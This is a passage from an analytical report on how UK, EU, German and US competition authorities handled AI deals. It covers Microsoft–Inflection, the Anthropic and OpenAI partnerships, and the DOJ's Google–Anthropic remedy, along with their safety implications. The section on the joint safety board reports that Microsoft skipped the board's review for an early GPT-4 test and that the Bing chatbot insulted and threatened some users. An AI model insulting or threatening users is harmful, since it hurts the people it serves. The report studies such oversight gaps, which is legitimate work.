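Microsoft and Inflection made competing products, so the CMA assessed the deal as a merger between rivals and did not test for foreclosure. Under its two theories of harm, the deal might reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in the foundation models that developers supply to businesses. At this first phase, a realistic prospect of harm in either would have been enough for an in-depth investigation.

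The evidence on chatbots clearly indicated that Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 by web visits and was much smaller than the ninth. Pi's share stayed roughly flat from January to April 2024 while many rivals grew. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection and contained no sign that Microsoft was reacting to its plans. Many of the rivals that the CMA questioned had never assessed Inflection or barely knew of it.

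Inflection thought it was best at emotional intelligence, or "EQ", which meant recognising how a user feels and answering accordingly. One rival called EQ very important for chatbots, while another expected it to matter more for uses such as online therapy but to remain a marginal advantage elsewhere. Several said that other companies' chatbots had it too, and nobody had an objective way of measuring it. The CMA concluded that competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

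Inflection had barely begun doing business with other companies. It had a waiting list on its website and had talked to some potential customers, but those the CMA contacted saw nothing in its models that they could not get elsewhere.

It was harder to judge how strong a competitor Inflection might have become. Inflection-2.5 was comparable to many competitors' models on the usual benchmarks, and it cost less to train than some of the leading ones. The CMA's guidelines allow it to find harm to innovation without proving that a new product would have succeeded. The CMA said it had found compelling evidence that Inflection would struggle to achieve its ambitions, but it redacted most of the details, so outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence was. Even so, clearance looks right on competition grounds, because it seems unlikely that losing the tenth-largest chatbot, whose share was flat,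 seriously weakened competition with ChatGPT.

### Germany and the European Union

The European Commission (2024) also thought the deal was a merger, which EU law calls a "concentration". It thought Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. But the deal fell below the EU's size thresholds, so in July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer the deal to it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, and seven did. On 3 September, the day before the CMA's decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina–Grail case that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

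One condition for a referral is that the deal threatens to affect competition significantly, and the Commission had considered that condition met. The CMA found no realistic prospect of such harm. The two views do not directly contradict each other, since the Commission was deciding only whether to open a review, but its evidence was never fully tested.

The Dutch competition authority (ACM) was among those that had asked for the review. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it said it feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, leaving consumers and businesses with less choice. It described Pi as a chatbot that offers emotional support and advice, but raised no concern about safety. The authority wants the power to call in small deals that look harmful.

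Germany's Bundeskartellamt can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country, under a threshold designed for startups with low sales. In November 2024 it found that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection at a high enough price, but that it could not review the deal because too few people in Germany used Pi (Bundeskartellamt, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the authority applied its separate turnover test to Inflection's whole turnover because it thought Microsoft had taken all of the company's competitive potential. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the value threshold to €300 million and counting a target's future operations in Germany, according to Noerr's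 *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*.

Three authorities agreed that hiring this team was a merger, but only the British one could review it. The thresholds that stopped the others are based on sales, price or local customers. These are poor guides to large-scale risk, because a lab can train a dangerous model before it has any customers in Germany.

### Safety in the CMA's decision

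The word "safety" appears twice in the CMA's 56-page decision. One use is in a list of measures for comparing models, next to computing efficiency, response time and user interface. The other is in a summary of rivals' views on emotional intelligence, which some of them considered one factor among several, "such as accuracy, price, speed, safety and security". "Safeguards" appears once, among the things a developer adds when turning a foundation model into a chatbot.

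None of these mentions leads to a finding. The published text does not compare Pi's safety with that of Copilot or ChatGPT, or mention Inflection's safety team or the company's promises to governments. It also does not give safety as a reason for the deal, though the CMA redacted much of the passage on the companies' reasons.

The law allowed the CMA to consider user safety, because how a companion chatbot treats a distressed user is clearly part of its quality. The CMA asked rivals about emotional intelligence, which is related to safety because a chatbot that recognises a user in crisis and responds well is safer than one that does not. It could have used the same questionnaire to ask how each company tested for harmful advice to vulnerable people. The answers would probably not have changed the result, because Pi had too few users to put much pressure on Microsoft or OpenAI to be more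 careful.

### Who keeps Inflection's promises

Inflection and Microsoft were among the first seven companies to make the July 2023 White House commitments, which included testing models, protecting their weights, and working towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies. Inflection still existed as a company after March 2024, so its commitments formally stayed with it, but it needed staff to carry them out.

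Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), published five months before the deal, described an in-house safety team independent of the company's product and technical teams. The team watched for suspicious activity around the clock and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Models that failed its tests could not be released. Inflection had also worked with mental-health professionals on how its models handled difficult conversations, and had begun to investigate whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. The CMA did not say whether the safety team moved to Microsoft, but Inflection lost almost all its staff, so it probably lost most of that team too.

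Little later evidence shows whether Inflection kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 30 indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 and Microsoft met 22. Because the study considered only public documents, a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments.

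A high score can also mislead. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Wang and colleagues' reason for Inflection's point closely resembles the wording of the company's October 2023 policy. If that policy was the source, Inflection received credit at the end of 2024 for a team that had probably left in March. Wang and colleagues also note that when MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, a year after they signed, only Inflection did not reply.

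Microsoft had made the same White House commitments as Inflection, so the staff moved from one signatory to another. However, the commitments did not require Microsoft to adopt Inflection's more demanding rule that an independent team could stop a launch. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so on a strict reading it may never have applied to Inflection-2.5. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies to account.

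Two months after the deal, Inflection and Microsoft signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks before a summit in France the following February. By then Inflection was turning to business customers, and it is unclear whether the company still planned to build models that posed such risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

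The CMA could not have made Microsoft adopt Inflection's safety policy as a condition of clearance. It can accept conditions at this stage only to solve a competition problem, and it had found none.

### Who looks after Pi

Inflection kept Pi and appointed a new chief executive, Sean White. On 26 August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its computing resources while it developed its business products. It also said users would be able to export their conversations, which could help them move to another chatbot. Microsoft's takeover of the computing clusters may have contributed to the strain, but the CMA redacted too much to confirm this.

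This matters for user safety because people used Pi for emotional support. A sudden limit can hurt someone who depends on a chatbot, and with less monitoring, a bad conversation can go unnoticed. After the deal, most of the people who best understood how Pi behaved worked for Microsoft, which had no responsibility for Pi beyond temporary technical support. In an ordinary takeover, one company would have owned the product and employed its developers. There is no evidence that the change harmed anyone, and Pi might have done no better without the deal. Microsoft argued that Inflection had too few users for subscriptions to be likely to pay for its model development.

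The CMA considered the August announcement only in deciding whether a merger had taken place. Microsoft cited it as proof that Inflection still controlled Pi's future.

### Whether the deal removed a frontier developer or created one

Inflection was arguably a frontier lab, or close to one. It had built what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. The CMA also saw documents from late 2022 to mid-2023, from a company whose name it redacted, that mentioned Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence. After the deal, Inflection set out to license Inflection-2.5 to other businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud. But the CMA's reasoning about how quickly models go out of date implies that a lab that has lost its developers will soon fall behind the frontier.

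Microsoft was also rebuilding its own model development, which it had reportedly cut back after investing in OpenAI. In August 2025 Microsoft AI began publicly testing MAI-1-preview, which it described as its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, using about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That October a new agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence independently. In November Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team with Simonyan as its chief scientist, so two of Inflection's founders were now leading Microsoft's own attempt to build frontier models.

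The number of companies trying to build such models may therefore have stayed the same, but one of the richest companies in the world replaced a small lab with money problems. That counts against the deal if well-funded rivals make the race more dangerous, unless Microsoft would have hired another team to do the same thing anyway. But Microsoft probably protects its models better than Inflection. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft two of the three points for securing model weights and Inflection none, though again they could count only what the companies had made public.

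An authority would have had few ways to prevent this outcome. Microsoft had completed the deal before the CMA opened its inquiry. The CMA might have been able to make Microsoft give up the licence, but it could not have ordered the engineers to return to Inflection.

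## The UK reviews of Amazon–Anthropic, Google–Anthropic and Microsoft–OpenAI

The CMA investigated five AI deals between December 2023 and March 2025. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA assessed the effect on competition of only one, the Inflection deal. The other four were partnerships, and the CMA closed each case after deciding that merger law did not cover the deal. Three of these partnerships involved Anthropic or OpenAI.

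The CMA could review a partnership only if it gave one firm at least material influence over the other and met a size threshold. Until the end of 2024, a deal met the threshold if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or if the deal met the 25% share of supply test, as Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff did. The CMA also has only four months to act after the deal is completed or the main facts become known, whichever is later.

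| Partnership and date of decision | Did the cloud provider gain influence? | Was the deal large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, 27 September 2024 | Left open | No |
| Google–Anthropic, 19 November 2024 | No | Turnover too low, share of supply left open |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 5 March 2025 | Yes, in 2019, but no step up to control since | Left open |

A case ends if any one condition fails, so the CMA never assessed whether any of these partnerships harmed competition, and no argument about safety could have affected the result. In both Anthropic decisions, the CMA described the company as specialising in AI safety and research but did not discuss safety further.

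### How a contract can give influence

The CMA set out its reasoning on contracts in the fourth partnership case, which concerned Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that might convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. It had no board seat or special voting rights. But Mistral had promised to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to offer its main commercial models there.

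In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA considered whether the contracts between a lab and its partner made the lab dependent on that partner. If a lab can get enough computing power for its next model from only one company, that company can deliver late or offer worse terms whenever the lab plans something the company dislikes. Knowing this, the lab may drop the plan before the company makes any threat. The CMA looked for exclusive terms that lock a lab in, and for terms that restrict its commercial freedom, such as a requirement to get the partner's consent. It said that a distribution contract could have the same effect if the lab depended on the partner's cloud to reach customers.

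Microsoft's partnership with Mistral passed the UK review easily. Microsoft supplied a fairly small share of Mistral's contracted computing power, other cloud providers sold Mistral's models, and the contracts did not require Microsoft's consent to Mistral's decisions.

Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* concludes that a firm can gain material influence without owning any shares. That goes well beyond the CMA's earlier practice with small shareholdings. In Amazon's investment in the delivery company Deliveroo, for example, the CMA found material influence at a 16% stake, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point*. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the dependency test "so vague and broad as to cast suspicion over almost any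 investment". The complaint is fair, since the CMA gave no figure for how much dependence is too much, but a fixed figure would be easy to avoid. It would also miss a lab that buys only a third of its computing power from its partner but cannot train a new model without it.

### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic went much further than Microsoft's with Mistral. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic had agreed to build future models on Amazon's own chips and to keep offering them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Amazon could also consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to a summary that the CMA published separately, Amazon would also hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic and have time to make a counteroffer. This right does not appear in the public version of the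 full decision.

The CMA said in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that all these kinds of rights could in principle contribute to material influence. Amazon consistently denied having material influence. The CMA did not need to decide whether it did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share did not reach 25% under any of the market definitions and measures the CMA tried.

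The share of supply test is badly suited to vertical deals. Amazon is one of the two largest cloud providers in the UK, but Anthropic does not rent out computing power, so the partnership could not increase Amazon's share. The two companies overlapped in AI models, but Amazon's own models, called Titan, were presumably too little used to bring the combined share near the test's 25% threshold.

### Google and Anthropic

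In the Google case the CMA did decide the question of influence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives several grounds for finding none:

- Google's shares carried no votes, and Google had no right to a seat on Anthropic's board.
- Google had consultation rights like Amazon's, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.
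- Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors.
- No contract required Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions.
- Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

The CMA could investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic only because of a private letter. Google's investments had been public since 2023, so the four-month time limit seemed to have expired. But the companies had set out some of Google's rights in a side letter, first signed in October 2022, which the CMA did not learn about until April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. They signed a new version in August 2024. Weil argues that the CMA used this version to restart the four-month period, although the letter seems to have made little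 difference to the outcome.

Part of this reasoning does not apply to Amazon. The CMA was reassured that Anthropic had a larger cloud provider than Google, namely Amazon. Google was a weaker counterweight to Amazon than Amazon was to Google. Outsiders cannot tell how much weaker, because the CMA redacted the percentages of computing power that Anthropic bought from each.

### What protects Anthropic's independence

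Anthropic has two main protections against its investors. First, Amazon's and Google's stakes carry no votes, so neither company can elect directors or vote down a plan to delay a model.

The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic told the CMA that the trust is an independent body meant to keep the company's governance in line with its mission, and that its trustees have no financial interest in the company. To Anthropic's knowledge, no trustee had ever worked for Google. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a set number of directors, and that number rises over time. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board.

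Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would presumably not count towards that majority, but other investors' shares might.

Both protections concern who chooses the directors, while the CMA's reasoning in Mistral concerns what directors are free to do once in office. Even if the trust had elected the whole board, the company would still need computing power the next year. If the board wanted to hold back a model that Amazon's customers were waiting for, Amazon could not outvote it but could offer worse terms in the next contract. The best protection against that is a second supplier, and Anthropic had one. After the Google decision, the company told TechRepublic that its independence was "integral both to our public benefit mission and to serving our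 customers".

### Whether the Amazon deal would now qualify

New thresholds came into force on 1 January 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A deal has to meet only one of them.

| Test | Since January 2025 | Amazon–Anthropic on the facts of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million | Not met, since it was below £70 million |
| Share of supply | Combined UK share of at least 25%, with an increase, and one firm has UK turnover above £10 million | Not met, since the CMA found no basis for 25% |
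| Hybrid | One firm has at least a 33% UK share of some product or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | Almost certainly met |

The hybrid test does not require the firms' businesses to overlap, so it can cover a vertical deal. Amazon's UK sales are more than £20 billion a year. The CMA's separate investigation of cloud computing put Amazon's share of UK spending on cloud infrastructure at 30–40%, which leaves unclear whether it meets the 33% threshold there. But the share can be in goods or services unrelated to AI, and Amazon probably sells well over a third of the e-books bought in Britain. Anthropic has a sufficient link to the UK because it sells Claude to British customers.

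The same deal would therefore meet the turnover test today, and the result would depend on whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, which the CMA left undecided in 2024. Amazon's role as primary cloud provider and the commitment to its chips suggest that it does, while the non-exclusive contracts and Google's presence suggest that it doesn't. If the CMA did find influence, it would still have to show harm to competition before it could require changes to the deal. Anthropic has also grown so fast that a deal with a new investor of any size would probably meet the turnover test.

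### Plans to narrow the tests

The British government wants to make these tests more predictable. Its consultation *Refining our competition regime*, opened in January 2026, proposed replacing two open-ended tests with closed lists.

Under the proposed reforms described in Conventus Law's *UK government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*, the CMA could consider only these factors when assessing material influence: shareholdings and voting rights, board seats, special votes or vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. Contracts for computing power would still count as commercial arrangements, so the reasoning in Mistral would still apply. The list omits a partner's expertise and standing in the industry, which the CMA considered in the Google case.

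The share of supply test would change more. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* lists the permitted measures as value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. The CMA was able to review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff because it counted visits to chatbot websites. Under the new list, it would have to argue that a visit is a "quantity". That argument might work for a free product, but it would invite a challenge.

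Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* calls the proposals "much more modest" than the fixed thresholds that other countries use. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supports most of the package. The *King's Speech 2026* in May included a Competition Reform Bill, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* took as confirmation that the government still intended to legislate. Keir Starmer's government, which made the proposals, has since ended. At the end of October, the consultation page still said that officials were analysing the responses.

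None of the proposals mentions safety. They would make it a little easier for a cloud provider to predict whether a partnership with a lab will lead to an investigation.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

UK law recognises three levels of control: material influence, the ability to determine a company's policy (de facto control), and legal control through a majority of votes. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next, but not an increase in influence within a level.

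The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA had not investigated at the time because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and the four-month limit for reviewing the deal had long since passed. When Microsoft added $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA again declined to investigate because it thought the level of control had not changed.

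The CMA took an interest after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to him and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. If Microsoft could reverse a decision by OpenAI's board, it might now control the company.

After reading the internal documents, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign. Microsoft was consulted about the new board only through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

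The rest of the evidence was mixed. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence. By September 2024 it was giving examples of how Microsoft used its position, most of which the CMA redacted. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through control of its computing power. But OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and made a deal with Apple. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, but kept a right of first refusal and stayed the exclusive supplier for the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. Six weeks later the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control.

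The CMA relied particularly on those recent changes. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* suggests the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI without finding that it had the power to review the partnership. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work.

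The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove said the CMA had been "defanged" and pointed to government pressure to support growth. The published evidence is consistent with the CMA's decision, but the CMA said that no bright line separates influence from control, so the decision rested partly on judgement. The CMA also stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless. It had worried that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software companies, but it never tested that theory.

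### The joint safety board and the test in India

Safety comes up once in the evidence that the CMA described, when OpenAI said that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. That may be true of budgets, but Microsoft and OpenAI had also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which the published decision does not mention, to review major new models before release.

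In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the safety board's approval. The report relied on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model without prior review by the safety board. When Microsoft launched the new Bing widely in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

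A second reviewer helps only if it is independent of the first and nobody can bypass it. If each company misses a dangerous flaw one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it one time in 25. If Microsoft approves whatever OpenAI approves because both want to launch, they still miss it one time in five. The Indian test was worse, because Microsoft was supposed to provide the second check but released the model without any joint check. One known lapse does not prove that the board was useless, and the companies have published too little about its other decisions for anyone to judge.

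UK merger law also gives companies a reason to avoid such boards. The CMA's main example of a contract term that confers influence is a requirement for the partner's consent to a course of action. A right to block the release of an unsafe model is a consent right over the lab's most important commercial decision. The CMA has never said how it would treat a veto limited to safety, and it might well regard one as too narrow to matter. But a cloud provider would be less likely to fall under merger control without one. A lab could get a similar check from an outside tester with no commercial stake, which would not raise a merger control issue.

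### The observer seat

Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023, after Sam Altman was fired and reinstated as chief executive. It gave up that right in July 2024, while authorities in Britain, the United States and the EU were examining the partnership. Microsoft said the observer was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. Giving up the seat also helped Microsoft's legal position, because the CMA counted it as evidence that the company's influence had limits.

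A board observer can read the board's papers, hear its discussions and ask questions. This access could make a lab safer. Microsoft had its own reputation to protect, and an observer who learned that OpenAI had skipped a safety test could have told Microsoft's managers, who controlled the computing power and much of the distribution. The access could also add to commercial pressure. If Microsoft had had an observer in November 2023, it might have learned of the plan to dismiss Altman in time to lobby against it.

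The public record contains more evidence of Microsoft putting commercial pressure on OpenAI than of Microsoft overseeing its safety. The examples of Microsoft's influence that the CMA left unredacted concern commercial matters, such as a proposed collaboration between OpenAI and a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. None shows Microsoft asking OpenAI to slow down or test more. In the one publicly known dispute over the joint safety process, Microsoft had bypassed it. The loss of the observer seat therefore probably removed a little commercial pressure and very little oversight. Both effects were small because the observer had no vote, the seat lasted about seven months, and OpenAI promised Microsoft regular meetings in its place.

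The change to the computing contract in January 2025 mattered more. While OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines, Microsoft could in principle have refused to supply a training run that it considered reckless. There is no public sign that it ever did, but no other company could have done so. The new terms let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, and join Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The change gave OpenAI more computing power and weakened Microsoft's ability to push it towards Microsoft's commercial goals, but it also brought in new investors who, like Microsoft, expect a return.

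## The proposal to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic

On 20 November 2024, the DOJ asked an American judge to make Google give up its stake in Anthropic. The CMA had decided the day before that Google had no material influence over the company. The DOJ made its request in a lawsuit about internet search, which it had filed in October 2020, before Anthropic existed, rather than in a merger review.

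### How a search case reached an AI lab

Google paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default on their products. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals had unlawfully protected Google's monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with the results. Mehta then had to choose a remedy. US courts can forbid the conduct that broke the law, and can also try to restore the lost competition and stop the monopolist from regaining its position by another route. The DOJ cited *Professional Engineers* for this rule, the same case in which the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence.

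The other route that worried the DOJ was AI, because people had begun to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. In the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024), government lawyers described AI products that answer queries as "the most likely long-term path for a new generation of search competitors". They argued that Google's investments in such companies would reduce the companies' incentive to challenge it. Besides selling its Chrome browser, Google would have had to accept these terms, most of them for ten years:

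- It could not own or acquire any interest in a search rival, a search distributor or a rival "query-based AI product".
- It had to disclose any such holdings, stop using them to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months.
- It needed the government's approval before investing in, collaborating with or buying a current or potential competitor in search.

People familiar with the DOJ's thinking told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the ban was meant to cover Google's stake in Anthropic. The connection to search was weak at the time, since Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had no web search feature until March 2025. The think tank ITIF objected in *Remedies in DOJ v. Google (Part II)* (2024) that the whole package of remedies went well beyond what was needed to stop the conduct Mehta had found unlawful.

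### Anthropic's objections

In February 2025 Anthropic asked to take part in the remedies hearing, saying the proposal had "blindsided" it. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products, according to MLex's summary of the filing, *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). The DOJ replied that it had raised the possibility of a forced split the previous October. It accepted a written brief from Anthropic but opposed testimony from co-founder Tom Brown as too late, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*.

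Anthropic's main argument was that a quick forced sale "could depress Anthropic's market value" and make it harder to raise capital, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. It also argued, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), that weakening Anthropic would strengthen much larger rivals, "creating the very injury to competition" that the DOJ wanted to cure. Godoy reported that Anthropic meant OpenAI and Microsoft.

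### Why the DOJ dropped the forced sale

The DOJ withdrew the demand on 7 March 2025. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered for the hearing showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but does not specify the evidence or the possible consequences.

They still worried that Google might use its capital to influence AI companies, so they proposed requiring notice instead. Google could keep its existing shares but would have to tell the government before investing in, collaborating with or buying a search competitor. Such a rule would have helped with a problem the CMA had just faced when it learned of Google's side letter with Anthropic 18 months after the companies signed it.

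The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, responded with the article *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (2025). As the title suggests, critics blamed the new Trump administration's politics. The timing fits that explanation, but the DOJ still wanted Google to sell Chrome, so it had not become lenient toward the company in general.

Anthropic opposed the notice rule too. Godoy reported that in a brief filed in May 2025 with two industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet, Anthropic called the rule a "significant disincentive" that would probably stop Google from investing in smaller AI companies at all. According to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*, it argued that without Google's money, "only the largest tech giants", including Google, would dominate the frontier. TechNet added that startups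 would lose technical help as well as capital.

This objection looks overstated. A notice requirement can delay a deal, which matters to a lab that needs money within weeks, but it does not forbid one. A company prepared to invest billions would probably accept the paperwork.

### What the court ordered

Judge Mehta ruled on 2 September 2025 that Google could keep Chrome and did not have to report its investments. He rejected the reporting rule because it had no relationship to the unlawful conduct, according to his summary of the ruling, which Picker (2025) reproduces in *Antitrust*. Google had broken the law through its distribution deals, not by buying shares in AI labs.

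AI still shaped the rest of the order, which lasts six years. Google may not pay a company to distribute Google's search engine, browser or Gemini chatbot on the condition that the company distributes no rival AI product. That could help Anthropic more directly than the sale of Google's stake would, because a phone maker that takes Google's money can also install Claude.

The court entered its final judgment in December 2025. Google appealed on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land, and the government filed its own appeal. The government mainly objects that Mehta let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). A government win on that point would not affect Google's stake in Anthropic. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to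 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. At the start of December 2026, the Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, listed no decision.

### How the investment grew

Court documents from early 2025 put Google's stake at about 14%, according to Allocations, a firm that sells investment services. Google has since pledged up to $40 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years, according to Parameter, a financial news site. The figures for Amazon come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), except for Amazon's total commitment, which comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

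| | By January 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's investment | $2.55 billion | Up to $40 billion pledged |
| Anthropic's promised spending on Google's cloud | At least $3 billion | $200 billion over five years |
| Amazon's investment | $8 billion | $18 billion invested, up to $33 billion committed |
| Anthropic's promised spending on Amazon's cloud | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |

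At the end of June 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, valued its holdings in unnamed private companies at about $124 billion. Sina's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, attributes that value to Google's stake in Anthropic. This is plausible because Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, at which a 14% stake would be worth about $135 billion.

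Anthropic has also applied to sell shares to the public. Its filing gives Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the offering price, and in November it reported no purchase under that option, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

### Whether anyone argued safety

There is no public sign that anyone raised safety. The DOJ didn't mention it when defending the ban on AI stakes or when later explaining why it dropped the ban. Press and legal accounts of Anthropic's two filings describe arguments about capital, technical help and competition. Judge Mehta rejected the notice rule because it was unrelated to the violation.

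Anthropic had a good legal reason to argue that the sale would itself damage competition. In *United States v. du Pont* (1961), which the DOJ cited, the Supreme Court held that judges can consider economic hardship only when choosing between effective remedies. If Mehta had treated harm to safety research the same way, it could have been a reason to prefer a notice rule to a forced sale, but not a reason to accept a remedy that failed to restore competition. This limit did not apply to an argument about harm to competition.

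### Whether a sale would have cost Anthropic money

A forced sale would not have reduced Anthropic's cash, because the buyers would have paid Google for its existing shares. But selling so many shares could have lowered the price at which Anthropic later sold new ones, and some buyers might have spent money on Google's shares that they would otherwise have invested in Anthropic. Google also could not have invested again while the order lasted.

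On 3 March 2025, four days before the DOJ dropped the plan, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At that price Google's 14% was worth about $8.6 billion, so Google would have had to sell, within six months, almost two and a half times as much stock as Anthropic had just sold. That would probably have pushed the price down. But if the price had been 20% lower, Anthropic could still have raised its $3.5 billion by selling 7.0% of the company instead of 5.7%.

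A large stake in Anthropic had been sold before. In 2024, the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its stake of about 8% to institutional investors for at least $884 million. Anthropic continued to raise billions of dollars afterward, but FTX, unlike Google, had not been supplying it with computing power.

PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's total capital at $126.8 billion by mid-2026. Even if Google had by then paid its full $40 billion pledge on top of its earlier investment, and Amazon its full $33 billion, other investors would have supplied about $51 billion. That is nearly five times what Google and Amazon together had invested when the DOJ's proposal was pending, so Anthropic could probably have replaced Google's money eventually.

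This evidence is limited because those investors were backing a company that still had Google's support. Most of the money also arrived after Anthropic's models had proved popular, and a shortage in 2025 might have delayed the models that attracted it.

### Computing power and independence

The restriction on collaboration could have hurt Anthropic more than the sale. If it covered the cloud contract, Anthropic would have needed the government's permission to keep using Google's chips. Anthropic seems to have feared this, since it warned the court about a remedy that "requires Google to terminate its relationship with Anthropic".

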